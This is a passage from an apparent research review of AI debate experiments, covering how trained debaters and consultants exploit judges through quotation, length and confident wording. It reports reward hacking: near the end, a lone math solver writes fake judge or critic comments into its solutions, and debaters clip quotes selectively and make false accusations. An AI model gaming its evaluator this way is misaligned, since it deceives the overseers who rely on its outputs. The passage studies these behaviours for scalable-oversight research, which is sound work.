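Radhakrishnan's reinforcement-learning experiment is the exception. The debater's Elo rating rose during training, but the amount it quoted stayed roughly constant, even though there was no limit on how much of the text it could quote. Radhakrishnan had planned to penalise quotation if it rose dramatically, but never needed to. He gives no figures, so the amount may have changed modestly, but a doubling would be hard to reconcile with "roughly constant".

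The simplest explanation is that the two projects started from different models. Radhakrishnan began with fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, and Claude models seem to quote heavily without any training on wins, judging by Khan and colleagues' counts. In three debates that Radhakrishnan published from the end of training, every argument contains two to four quotes, some of them a paragraph long. If the model quoted this much from the start, adding more might not have helped it. Arnesen and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, which had more room to change. In the two debates they published for the original model, it didn't quote the story at all, and their supervised version filled much of its speeches with repeated sentences.

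The number of speeches may also matter. Radhakrishnan's debaters made one argument each, while Arnesen's group gave theirs a second speech, in which a debater can add new quotes or repeat earlier ones. The group also trained separate models for debates with one speech per side. Counting the quotes in those speeches would show how much of the increase depends on the second speech.

Differences in the reward could also have had an effect. Arnesen's group compared speeches for the same answer, so an extra quote that helped one of them earned credit directly. Radhakrishnan compared speeches for opposite answers, where the difficulty of the assigned answer could easily hide such a small benefit. Radhakrishnan's judge was also in training for part of the project, and it may have stopped rewarding quotes that didn't help it judge.

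The rules for quoting explain the least about why the projects' results differ. In all three projects, a program checked the quotes against the text and the judge saw the result. Radhakrishnan's rules were the most permissive, which should have made an increase in quoting more likely.

A debater can also get better at choosing quotes while quoting the same amount. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and concluded that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for its side. This was only one person's rough reading, but it fits the rise in Elo. Counting quotes could therefore miss the improvement that matters most for refuting false claims.

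### Why judges reward verified quotes

A judge who can't see the story has good reason to value quotes, but language models did not do so reliably until the experimenters prompted them to. With the first prompts Khan and colleagues wrote, the judge gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones. When they edited finished debates on 150 questions, either removing one side's quote tags or relabelling that side's verified quotes as unverified, the judge's accuracy hardly changed.

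The experimenters then rewrote the judge's prompt to explain the quote system in more detail and to stress that only verified quotes deserve trust. With the new prompt, the judge's accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes lost their verified status and low when the correct side's did. The quoted words were the same, so the judge was responding to the label. Best-of-N used a preference model with similar instructions. The stronger debaters therefore favor verified quotes partly because the experimenters told the judge to trust them.

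Human judges reported a similar habit. After the fourth of their preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues sent a questionnaire to their 21 judges. Of the 16 who replied, 13 (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. The sample is small, and people don't always know what persuaded them. The judging website also drew attention to quotes by highlighting verified ones in green and unverified ones in yellow.

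The judge that Arnesen and colleagues used probably learned its preference for verified quotes from people. Its debate prompt explains what the labels mean, but only its consultancy prompt includes the instruction to trust nothing except verified quotes. The judge was also trained on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. If the people who gave those verdicts relied on quotes, a model trained to predict their verdicts would learn to do the same.

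### Whether quotation favours the truth

The best evidence that quotes help a judge find the truth comes from an experiment in which Khan and colleagues compared three conditions: debaters could submit only quotes, only arguments without quotes, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the debaters, with best-of-16 selection for the debaters. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone, lower with the usual combination of quotes and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancies.

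Khan and colleagues think the judge was less accurate without quotes because debaters could lie easily. They also conclude that adding arguments to the quotes made the judge less accurate because free text of any kind helps the side with the wrong answer. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

In the invented story about the spaceship captain, debaters could refute each other using only quotes. One side might quote a crew member's complaint as evidence of a mutiny. The other could answer with a passage that places the order to turn around a day earlier, and the judge could infer how that undercuts the claim. Debaters who only quote can therefore use different lines of attack, as long as they choose different passages.

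But the higher accuracy under the quotes-only rule doesn't show that the quoting habit debaters learned in training will have the same effect. The rule kept both sides from misdescribing a passage, while a trained debater that quotes twice as much can still surround its quotes with false explanations.

Both sides can also learn the habit. Suppose that each quote from the correct side raises the judge's log-odds for the right answer by a, and each quote from the wrong side lowers them by b. If both sides use n quotes, the log-odds of the right answer are

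n(a − b)

Under these assumptions, more quotation helps the judge only if quotes for the right answer are stronger on average than quotes for the wrong one. If a and b are equal, the judge learns nothing, no matter how long the quotes are.

When a is larger than b, more quotes should help the judge considerably. A judge with 75% confidence in the right answer has odds of 3 to 1. Doubling the number of equally informative quotes doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds to 9 to 1 and raises confidence to 90%. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, quoted words nearly doubled but accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because a judge's accuracy over many questions differs from its confidence on one, and training changed more than quotation. Still, the small gain suggests that many of the added words were repeated, irrelevant or about as useful to one side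 as to the other.

The QuALITY questions give the wrong side plenty to quote, which is partly why Khan and colleagues recommend the dataset. Many passages can make the best wrong answer look true, so models that tend to be honest are less likely to give up when they have to defend it. This choice of questions therefore reduces the gap between a and b, and quotation might help the judge more on questions with less misleading evidence.

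Two debates from the paper's appendix show how a genuine quote can mislead. In the first, the question is what a girl called Teena does on a hike with her friend Eddie. The wrong side claims that he teaches her about isotopes on the way and quotes his explanation, which really is in the story. The correct side replies that he gives the explanation later, at dinner, and shows this by quoting Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The human judge picks the correct answer with 85% confidence.

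The second debate concerns two aliens in Tangier. One of them, Paul, is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The side arguing for the wrong answer attributes the narrator's description of his work to Paul. In its second and third speeches, the other side points out the error but never quotes a passage that identifies the speaker. The judge chooses the wrong answer with 55% confidence and explains that the highlighting made the quote seem more likely to be Paul's. But the software had highlighted both sides' quotes, and it doesn't check who is speaking.

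The check can also put the correct side at a disadvantage. In one of the debates Radhakrishnan published, the debaters argue over whether a character called Dan brought his companion to a factory or a prison. The correct side's main evidence is a passage in which their machine passes through a barred door, but the program labelled it unverified. It verified all three of the wrong side's quotes. The program could reject a quote for a harmless copying error, so its label partly measured how carefully a debater copied.

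### Three versions of one debate

Arnesen and colleagues published debates on two randomly selected questions, each argued by the original Llama 3, the supervised model and the fully trained debater. The first question is what Edmund wanted to ask his girlfriend, Linda. One side answers that he wanted her to live with him for a while, and the other that he wanted to marry her forever. Edmund has rehearsed several proposals, but a broken elevator keeps him from reaching Linda on time. The wording of the proposals strongly supports the first answer.

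The original model greets the "esteemed judge" and "fellow debaters", numbers its points and quotes none of the story. It gives many reasons, most of them poor. For example, it argues that Linda can't be ready for marriage because she cares so much about punctuality. The side arguing for marriage also mentions that Edmund had prepared three approaches, and treats this as proof that he wanted a permanent commitment. Because it doesn't quote the approaches, a judge can't tell that they suggest the opposite. The missing quotes don't show that the model was unable to find evidence, because it hadn't been trained to quote and the prompt didn't explain how.

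The supervised model drops the greetings and quotes about 80 words over the four speeches. The marriage side finds a passage in which Edmund admits that he loved Linda "in more than a Non-P way". Non-P ("Non-Permanent, No Progeny") is a kind of temporary marriage in the story. The other side answers that this was a private thought and doesn't change what Edmund planned to ask. This refutation is sound and directly addresses the opponent's best evidence. But both debaters then repeat the same few sentences until they reach the length limit.

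The fully trained model quotes about 460 words. The side defending the temporary arrangement begins by quoting Edmund's proposal, in which he is "temporarily" in love and wants to share Linda's life "for a while". It also quotes his belief that Linda valued her independence too much to accept anything but a Non-P marriage. The supervised model had referred to Linda's values without giving the judge any evidence of them.

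In the marriage side's main quote, Edmund says he will need "a wife for at least a year or two", which is hard to reconcile with a permanent marriage. So a quote can inform the judge even when the debater who chose it draws the wrong conclusion, which may partly explain why accuracy was highest when debaters could submit only quotes.

Much of the extra quotation is less useful. All four speeches include the sentence about needing a wife for a year or two, and almost half of the quoted words duplicate text quoted elsewhere in the debate. About two thirds of the marriage side's quoted words come from a passage in which Edmund kicks the elevator door and looks up a phone number, which reveals nothing about his proposal. All four speeches break off mid-quote. One of these cut-off quotes is only "So I rehe", and the program still marked it as genuine.

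The marriage side also quotes Edmund's admission of love more selectively. The supervised model quoted the full sentence, including his comment that he wouldn't have admitted this to Linda. The trained model starts its quote just after that comment, leaving out the words that most help its opponent. The shortened quote still passes the check. In this version, the opponent never objects that the feeling was private, although the omitted comment would have been good evidence for it.

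Instead, the opponent claims that the sentence about needing a wife isn't in the story, then offers an identical sentence as the actual wording. It had made a similar accusation in its opening speech, before it could see anything the other side had written, and had attached it to two genuine quotes of its own. A careful judge would notice that the program had verified both copies of the sentence. The habit might come from the imitation data, because Khan and colleagues instructed their debaters to point out when an opponent provided no quotes. But the supervised model doesn't make this accusation in either of its published debates, so the reward may have strengthened the habit, or the accusation may have appeared by chance.

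The second question asks how many times a passenger called Mrs. Perkins runs into an actress called Darling Toujours. In the fully trained version, the side arguing for two meetings makes a strong case by quoting a passage for each. In its second speech, it quotes nothing and repeats that it has already provided "direct quotes" and that its opponent lacks evidence, although the opponent has quoted more of the story. Here, talk of quotes is a stock phrase, much like the original model's greetings.

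The other side quotes long passages about Mrs. Perkins and a man called Johnny, and admits that Darling isn't in the first. It then tries to dismiss the second meeting as a conversation between Darling and her companion, but its own quote shows the two of them sitting down opposite a woman they don't at first recognise, who is evidently Mrs. Perkins. The trained debaters thus still misread passages they have copied correctly.

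The words inside verified quotes, added up over all four speeches, come to roughly these totals:

| Version | Debate about Edmund's proposal | Debate about Mrs. Perkins |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised model | 80 | 135 |
| Fully trained debater | 460 | 215 |

The fully trained model quotes more than five times as much as the supervised model in the first debate and about 60% more in the second. Arnesen and colleagues measured an average increase of 96% across their test debates, so neither debate is typical in this respect, even though the researchers chose the questions at random.

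Two debates are also too few to show that a line of attack has disappeared. Only the supervised model raised the objection about Edmund's private feelings, but each version argued the question just once, so the supervised model might have raised it by chance and the fully trained model might raise it in another sample. The transcripts end before the judge's decision, so they don't show whether the objection, the shortened quote or the false accusation affected the result.

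## Length and confident wording

A debater can also try to win by writing more or sounding more certain. Neither tactic requires a better argument, so the side with the wrong answer can use both. Khan and colleagues tested length directly and found that a model judge favoured longer arguments. They then limited length so strictly that their debaters had little opportunity to exploit this preference. The evidence on confident wording is thinner. It appears throughout the published transcripts, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Arnesen and colleagues counted it.

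### The judge's preference for longer arguments

When Khan and colleagues compared early versions of their debaters, speeches that a debater had revised after criticism won more often than the plain version's speeches. The revised speeches were also much longer, because the debater had added what the critic suggested, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge was responding to better arguments or just to more text.

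Khan and colleagues held a tournament between six debaters on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters were three versions each of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Elo ratings rose with length. They call this verbosity bias, which they describe as favouring longer arguments even when those arguments are worse.

The tournament is good evidence that the judge favoured longer arguments, but weaker evidence that the longer arguments were worse. A debater with 300 words has room for more quotes and replies, so the judge may have had good reasons to prefer it. The debaters' prompt included a rule of thumb that a short paragraph and one quote take about 100 words. By that measure, a debater in the invented story about the spaceship captain could raise one objection to the mutiny theory in 100 words and three in 300, and a sensible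 judge would find the longer speech more convincing.

The claim that the judge mistook length for skill is based on the researchers' own reading of the debates. A direct test would be to pad a 100-word argument to 300 words with restatements and check whether the judge's confidence rises.

The main tournament limited length, so its results give a rough idea of how much the extra words had helped. There, GPT-4-Turbo with revision beat plain GPT-4-Turbo in only 50.4% of debates. Claude 2.1 gained slightly more from revision, winning 54.4% against its plain version. Best-of-4 selection, which involves no rewriting, beat the revised GPT-4-Turbo 56.6% of the time. Much of revision's early advantage may therefore have come from length, at least for GPT-4-Turbo. But the prompts had also changed since the early experiments, so the difference may not be due to length alone.

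Two other models judged the same transcripts. GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the revised GPT-4-Turbo to the plain one in 54.1% of debates, and Claude 2.1 did so in 50.6%. Revised speeches tended to be longer than others, even within the limits, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have had a stronger bias toward length. It may also have favored something else that revision added.

### Word limits and uniform speeches

After the length tournament, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100-word arguments and rejected any under 70 or over 150 words. They based this range on how well the models followed instructions. GPT-4-Turbo usually came close to the target, while Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot it by 70 words.

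The researchers' program requested three drafts for each argument it needed, so best-of-16 selection started from 48 drafts. If too few met the limits, the program added rejected drafts, shortening those that were too long and marking them as truncated. The researchers also limited the critic to two bullet points and 150 words. When they allowed it five points, debaters tried to act on all of them and ignored their own word limit.

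The program applied the length filter before the preference model rated the arguments, so any preference the model had for long arguments could rarely affect which one was chosen. The model could still have rated a 150-word argument above a 70-word one, but GPT-4-Turbo's arguments clustered around 100 words, which left little variation in length to select from.

The other studies also limited length. Michael and colleagues allowed their human debaters 750 characters per turn, or roughly 125 words, and at most 250 of those characters could be quotation. Their judges decided when to end a debate and lost a small part of their score for each extra round, so they had a reason to keep debates short. Kenton and colleagues based their setup and prompts on Khan's wherever they could.

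In the six complete debates that Arnesen and colleagues published, at least 22 of the 24 speeches break off mid-sentence. This happens with all three versions of the model, including the original Llama 3. A model that already fills its length allowance can't write longer speeches after training, so even if the judge did prefer length, training could only have changed how the debater used the space.

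The experimenters' limits therefore partly explain the uniform lengths in these studies, so those lengths can't show what debaters would have learned without limits. A researcher who pooled Khan's speeches would find most of GPT-4-Turbo's close to 100 words, but the prompt and the filter are enough to explain that. The length tournament suggests that unrestricted debaters would have come to give longer speeches, and a critic that researchers trained in 2026 without a word limit did come to write long critiques.

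A word limit can also affect which objections a debater makes. In the captain story, an objection based on the order of events needs two passages, to show when the captain gave the order and when the crew began to complain. An objection based on the captain's log needs only one. Suppose a debater drafts equal numbers of both, and 40% of the drafts about the order of events run over the limit, compared with 10% of those about the log. Rejecting the overlong drafts leaves 60 of every 100 about the order of events and 90 of every 100 about the log. The log's share rises from 50% to 60% before any judge has expressed a preference. Comparing rejected drafts with accepted ones would show whether something like this happened.

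### Long and short debates with human judges

Khan and colleagues also tested length with human judges. In a trial that began in November 2023, the judges gave 578 verdicts on 32 questions. Some transcripts had arguments of 80 to 110 words, and others had arguments of 300 to 350. The researchers hadn't enforced word limits in their four earlier trials with human judges.

Across all the human trials with fixed transcripts, which also varied the models and prompts, judges of debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time, so tripling the length of the arguments seems unlikely to have had a large effect on accuracy. A moderate effect is harder to rule out. If the 578 verdicts were split evenly among short debates, long debates, short consultancies and long consultancies, each group would contain about 145, and the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between short and long debates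 would be about 7 percentage points. The true margin is probably larger, because many of the verdicts concern the same questions.

The trial also addresses a different question from the tournament. Both debaters in a transcript had the same limit, so the results show whether more text helps people find the right answer, not whether people favour the longer of two speakers. A judge with a strong bias towards length could do equally well with short and long debates, since neither side would have an advantage. To test people for the bias found in GPT-4-Turbo, experimenters would have to give one side 100 words and the other 300, then swap the limits.

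In the questionnaire that Khan and colleagues sent out shortly before the length trial, 9 of the 16 judges who replied found longer debate arguments easier to judge, and 6 saw no difference. But a longer argument can be easier to judge without being more persuasive.

When each speech has the same word limit, the judge of a debate reads twice as much as the judge of a consultancy, and debate might have produced better verdicts for that reason alone. Khan and colleagues therefore allowed consultants 300 words per argument and debaters 150, which gave both formats the same maximum of 900 words over three rounds. Debate still produced better verdicts. The human debates that Michael and colleagues collected also led to more accurate verdicts than the consultancies, even though they were about a third shorter.

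### Two explicit statements that aren't in the story

The debate about the travelling family, Arnesen and colleagues' main example of their trained model, shows how debaters can word claims more confidently than the evidence supports. In the opening speeches, one debater claims that the family's missionary purpose is "explicitly stated", and the other uses the same phrase about the motive of financial gain. Neither copied the phrase, because they wrote these speeches without seeing each other's.

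Each debater draws an inference from a quote and presents it as something the text states. In the first quote, a character called Reba expects to build up a community and have as many babies as the family wants, but she doesn't mention a mission. In the second, the grandfather complains that his relatives are waiting to inherit the hundred million dollars he made, but he doesn't give money as the reason for the journey.

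A judge can catch this exaggeration by comparing the claim with the quote beside it. Confident claims about what the story leaves out are harder to check. In their second speeches, one side asserts that the story mentions no financial motive for the journey, and the other asserts that it mentions no religious or humanitarian one. The quote checker can't confirm that something is missing from a story of several thousand words, so the judge has to rely on the opponent to produce a counterexample.

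The accusation of misinterpretation that opens both second speeches sounds decisive too, but it would fit almost any debate.

### Confident words before and after training

Only the fully trained model argued the family debate, so it can't show whether training made the wording more confident. The debates about Edmund's proposal and Mrs. Perkins are more useful because three versions of the model argued both. The table counts three kinds of wording in these two debates, excluding quotes from the stories. In each cell, the first number is for the Edmund debate and the second is for the Perkins debate.

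| Version | "Clear", "clearly", "explicit" or "explicitly" | Hedges with "possible" or "not necessarily" | Accusations of misreading the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| Supervised model | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Fully trained debater | 6 and 9 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 8 |

The largest change came when the model learned to imitate earlier debates, before it received any reward for winning. It stopped using these hedges and began to call things clear or explicit. Most of its examples were speeches that GPT-4-Turbo wrote under Khan's instruction to sound assertive, so that instruction could have shaped the habits of a different model in another project.

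Preference training didn't make the debater use these words more often. The total fell from 20 to 15, but the trained debater also used much more of its space for quotes. Outside the quotes, the rate was a little over one per hundred words in both debates.

The original model also used confident wording. It used the phrase "firmly believe" five times, and the two later versions never did. Its confident phrases were about its own opinion, while those in the later versions were about the text, such as "The story clearly shows". A word list that included "firmly believe" would make the change look smaller. Claims about the text may also matter more when the story is hidden from the judge, who then can't check them.

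In the debate about Mrs. Perkins, this kind of confidence doesn't help the judge decide which side is right. In the supervised version, both sides say the story "clearly shows" their answer, although one argues for two meetings and the other for one. In the fully trained version, both sides say the story is "clear and unambiguous".

Accusations of misreading are more likely to be a habit that training strengthened. The trained debater made eight in the debate about Mrs. Perkins, such as "an incomplete reading of the story". One was in an opening speech, before that side had seen any of its opponent's arguments. The pattern also appears in the family debate, so it looks like a stock reply. But the same model made no such accusation in the debate about Edmund, where the supervised version made one, so the evidence comes from only two of three debates.

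Confident wording may affect the judge's decisions even if the rate of confident words stays stable. Preference training compares two speeches and can only reward differences between them. If every speech already sounds certain, the judge never compares a confident version with a cautious one.

Suppose that confident wording raises the judge's confidence by 0.05. At the optimum of Arnesen's loss, this doubles the odds that the model uses such wording. If half of the supervised model's speeches sound confident, training raises the share to 67%. If 95% of them do, training raises the share only to about 97%, a change too small to notice in a handful of transcripts.

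The same restriction applies to best-of-N selection. In Khan's example about the narrator and the fake alien, the preference model gave the two candidate arguments different scores, but neither argument hedges, so the model was not comparing a confident argument with a cautious one. One argument calls the narrator's dismissal of the alien "palpable", and the other says his suspicion and lack of respect "clearly indicate" his view.

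### Preventing debaters from conceding

Khan and colleagues also tried to remove concessions, the least confident speeches of all. Their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, even after explicit instructions not to. The researchers attribute this to earlier training that encouraged honesty.

The researchers reduced concessions by Claude 2.1 by adding a message to the prompt before each speech, in which the debater appeared to confirm the answer it would defend. Revision made concessions more common, because the critic sometimes demanded evidence that a debater with the wrong answer couldn't supply. The researchers therefore reminded debaters not to concede during revision and allowed them to ignore advice that would weaken their case. Small changes in wording also affected concessions, and rephrasing part of the consultant's prompt once caused them on an extra 3% of the questions.

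The experimenters had a good reason for this work. If a debater concedes whenever it is wrong, the judge's task is trivial, and the resulting accuracy is weak evidence of how debate would work with a model that argues to win even when it is wrong. But the experimenters therefore partly caused the uniform confidence of the speeches, as they did the uniform length.

It may also have removed useful information. If a model hedges more when it defends a false answer, its hedging helps the judge find the truth. Suppose a debater hedges in 30% of its speeches for wrong answers and 10% for right ones. Assuming the two sides hedge independently, when only one side hedges, that side is wrong about 79% of the time. Once both sides always sound certain, the judge loses this clue. Rewarding wins would probably have the same effect, since a debater that hedges will tend to lose.

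### Overconfident judges and confident speakers

Khan and colleagues measured judges' confidence in their own verdicts, not how confidently the debaters wrote. They compared the probabilities GPT-4-Turbo gave its chosen answers with how often those answers were right, using the transcripts their human judges had read. The model was consistently overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study were fairly well calibrated overall, but too confident when they felt most certain.

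Overconfidence in a judge is different from a preference for confident speakers, though the two are easy to confuse. A judge is overconfident if, for example, it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Such a judge might still ignore tone and reach its verdicts by counting verified quotes. Another judge might never report more than 60% confidence but still favor whichever debater sounds more certain.

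Correcting a judge's overconfidence doesn't necessarily stop it from favoring the side that sounds more certain. Arnesen and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge gave overconfident probabilities, which fine-tuning largely corrected. They checked this on transcripts from the same collections as the training data. If both sides in those debates usually sounded equally certain, they would have learned little about how the judge responds when only one side hedges.

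Self-play can hide the preference in the same way. When two copies of a model sound equally certain, neither gains an advantage, and the judge's accuracy may not suffer. The preference would matter more in training, where the judge's confidence determines which of two speeches for the same answer the model learns to imitate.

### Testing for a confident style

A test of the judge should change the wording of a speech and nothing else. An experimenter could take real speeches and write a confident and a cautious version of each, with the same quotes and the same reasons in the same order. The opponent's speech would stay fixed. If C is the judge's confidence in the debater's answer, the effect of confident wording is

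T = average of [C(confident version) − C(cautious version)]

A positive T would mean the judge rewards confident wording. The experimenter should calculate T separately for right and wrong answers, because confident wording that helps only the wrong side would do more harm than wording that helps both sides equally. The two versions also need to be the same length. Hedges add words, so a judge that prefers long speeches could favour the cautious version for its length, which would hide a preference for confident wording.

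Testing the debater requires counting confident phrases and hedges per hundred words of its own text, excluding quotes, because a debater that quotes more has less room for either. As with other habits, the right baseline is the supervised model, given the same questions, assigned answers and prompts, with many speeches per question.

The count should also record whether each confident claim is justified. "Explicitly stated" is accurate when the quote beside it states the point, and a debater may use the phrase more often because it has found better evidence. Someone who has read the story could mark each use as accurate or exaggerated. If exaggerated uses increased with training while accurate ones stayed level, that would be evidence that the debater had learned to sound certain without finding better support.

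## How an opponent changes the tactics that training selects

A judge can reward quotation, length and confident wording whether or not anyone argues back. To isolate the opponent's effect, researchers have to compare similar models trained with and without one. Arnesen and colleagues did this in 2024 with stories hidden from the judge, and Google DeepMind did it in 2026 with mathematics problems. In both projects, the model trained alone learned ways of pleasing the judge that the model trained in debate did not. But an opponent can exploit the judge too, and the DeepMind researchers had to limit the length of the opponent's arguments to stop it from winning almost every time.

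### Consultants that quoted less and repeated themselves

Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants in almost the same way as their debaters, starting from the same version of Llama 3. But a consultant wrote two speeches, and no opponent replied to either.

Training made the consultants more persuasive, but the judge's verdicts became no more accurate. The judge sided with the final version about half the time, up from 36% for the supervised version. The final consultant used 70% fewer quotes than the supervised one, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters, by contrast, nearly doubled the number of words they quoted.

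The drop in quotes is weak evidence on its own, because the counts varied so much that the drop was barely statistically significant. It does fit Arnesen and colleagues' explanation that an unsupported claim looks worse beside a supported one. In the invented story about the spaceship captain, a consultant can assert that the captain feared a mutiny without giving any evidence. In a debate, the judge reads the same assertion next to a verified passage from the captain's log, so the missing evidence is easier to notice.

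An opponent doesn't automatically remove the reward for a superficial tactic, though. The training procedure compares two speeches made against the same opponent. If repeating a quote raises the judge's confidence by five points, the speech that repeats it still wins the comparison, even if the opponent also repeats quotes. The opponent changes what the model learns only if the opponent's speech makes the tactic less effective. In the published debate about Edmund's proposal, both trained debaters still repeated many of their quotes.

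Some of the consultants' repetition may come from the task. A debater can use its second speech to answer the opponent, while a consultant can only add support for its earlier claims. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants to write a single speech. With these consultants, the judge's accuracy tended to rise with the consultant's skill, although the trend wasn't statistically significant. If the trend is real, part of the problem with the two-speech consultants was having to fill a second speech. The stronger preference setting used for consultants is another possible cause.

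Khan and colleagues found a related problem using best-of-N selection, which doesn't change a model's weights. As selection made their consultants more persuasive, those arguing for wrong answers improved faster, and the judge's accuracy fell. With their strongest models, GPT-4-Turbo judged 54% of consultancies and 76% of debates correctly, while people judged 78% and 88% correctly. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending true answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of false ones.

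Those consultants could mislead judges using only genuine quotes. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from the consultant. Often the consultant had quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. A judge can ask for contrary evidence, but if the consultant offers none, the judge can't tell whether any exists. In the spaceship story, a debate opponent could quote the log.

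Questions from the judge provided some of the resistance that an opponent would. When Khan and colleagues ran more rounds with a model judge, consultants arguing for wrong answers became less persuasive, perhaps because the questioning made the judge less inclined to agree. Arnesen's judge asked no questions, so the consultants in that study faced even less resistance.

### Whether the tactics persuade a different judge

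If a model has learned something generally persuasive, it should also do well with a judge that played no part in its training. To test this, Arnesen and colleagues compared the win rates of several versions of each model from the training run under the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge that had supplied the rewards and under GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with no fine-tuning. The correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

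The debaters that did better with the training judge therefore also did better with GPT-4o, but some of the consultants' progress seems to have depended on the judge they trained with. Suppose a consultant learns to end each speech with "the story leaves no doubt" because the training judge happens to respond to those words. If GPT-4o ignores them, the consultant's win rate rises with the training judge but not with GPT-4o. Quoting a decisive passage should impress both judges.

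There are other possible reasons for the gap. The consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, from 36% to about 50%, while the debaters' ran from 31% to 67%. A narrow range lowers a correlation even when the judges disagree by the same amount. If GPT-4o's win rates equal the training judge's plus random differences with standard deviation s, and the training judge's win rates have standard deviation d, the expected correlation is

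r = 1 / √(1 + (s/d)²)

By a rough calculation, the consultants' narrower range explains only part of the gap between their correlation of 0.51 and the debaters' 0.98. The debaters' correlation implies that s/d is about 0.20. The consultants' range is only 39% as wide, so random differences of the same size would raise s/d to about 0.52 and reduce the correlation to 0.89. The differences would have to be about three times as large to reduce it to 0.51.

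A judge's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking could explain more. Before any consultancy training or fine-tuning of the judge, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge partly to correct this, but did not fine-tune GPT-4o. If GPT-4o also agrees with most consultants by default, its verdicts may barely differ between them, even when some are generally more persuasive than others. In a debate, the judge hears from both sides, so this tendency has much less effect.

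The high correlation for debaters is also a weak test because both judges come from the same company and the same generation of models, so they probably share many preferences. GPT-4-Turbo favours longer arguments, for example, and if GPT-4o has the same bias, a debater that exploited it could do equally well with both. A correlation of 0.98 makes it unlikely that the debaters relied on quirks of the fine-tuned judge, but they could still have relied on weaknesses that both models share.

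Khan and colleagues used a more varied set of judges, with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 all judging the same tournament. Some debaters' rankings changed, but stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts under all three judges. GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments, so the result with Claude 2.1 shows some transfer from one company's model to another's.

Transfer was incomplete, since GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose less with the debaters' skill when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments. GPT-4-Base had different preferences, but it may also have been a worse rater. It favored whichever answer came first so strongly that Khan and colleagues couldn't use it to measure a judge's confidence. The comparison is also approximate, because they assumed that each debater's Elo rating stayed the same when the preference model changed.

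Human judges may respond to different things than model judges do. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 selection and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Model judges had rated them 79 and −60, a gap that implies Claude would win 69% of debates between the two. With human judges, the results for both were very similar, and clearly worse than for GPT-4-Turbo, which model judges had rated 141. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people would rank debaters differently than model judges do. The evidence is indirect, because people didn't judge the two weaker models against each other.

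### A mathematics solver with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests the effect of an opponent on problems where the judge has all the information it needs. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. On its own, the judge solved 67% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

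In the baseline, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In debate, a critic first writes an argument against the solution, and the judge reads both. The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's is the remaining share. The same model plays both roles, with different prompts, and each player can reason privately before writing. Unlike the hidden-story debaters, the solver chooses its own answer.

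Correct answers played no part in these rewards. The researchers used them only to track the solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability, which they measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

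MCC is low for a judge that accepts nearly everything, even if most of its verdicts are right. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 68 of those and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 71% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.15. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.52. The researchers treated a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

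With the solver alone, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The rewards kept rising while the solver's accuracy passed its peak and declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. The peaks themselves differed by about two percentage points:

| Training | Source of the solver's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge's votes | 3 | 72.6% |
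| Solver and critic | Judge's votes after a critique | 4 | 74.8% |
| Solver alone, with answer checking | Match with the reference answer | 1 | 77.3% |

So the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important than the peak. Without reference answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and wouldn't know when to stop training.

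The solver also learned more slowly in debate, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train it. Slower learning could delay reward hacking along with everything else, so part of the stability may come from the slower learning rather than from the critic. Training a solver alone at the lower rate would show how much.

### The lone solver's imaginary judge

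The solver that trained alone learned to win by writing comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or the critic, a tactic that hardly depended on the problem. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. No other model measured in these studies settled so completely on one tactic.

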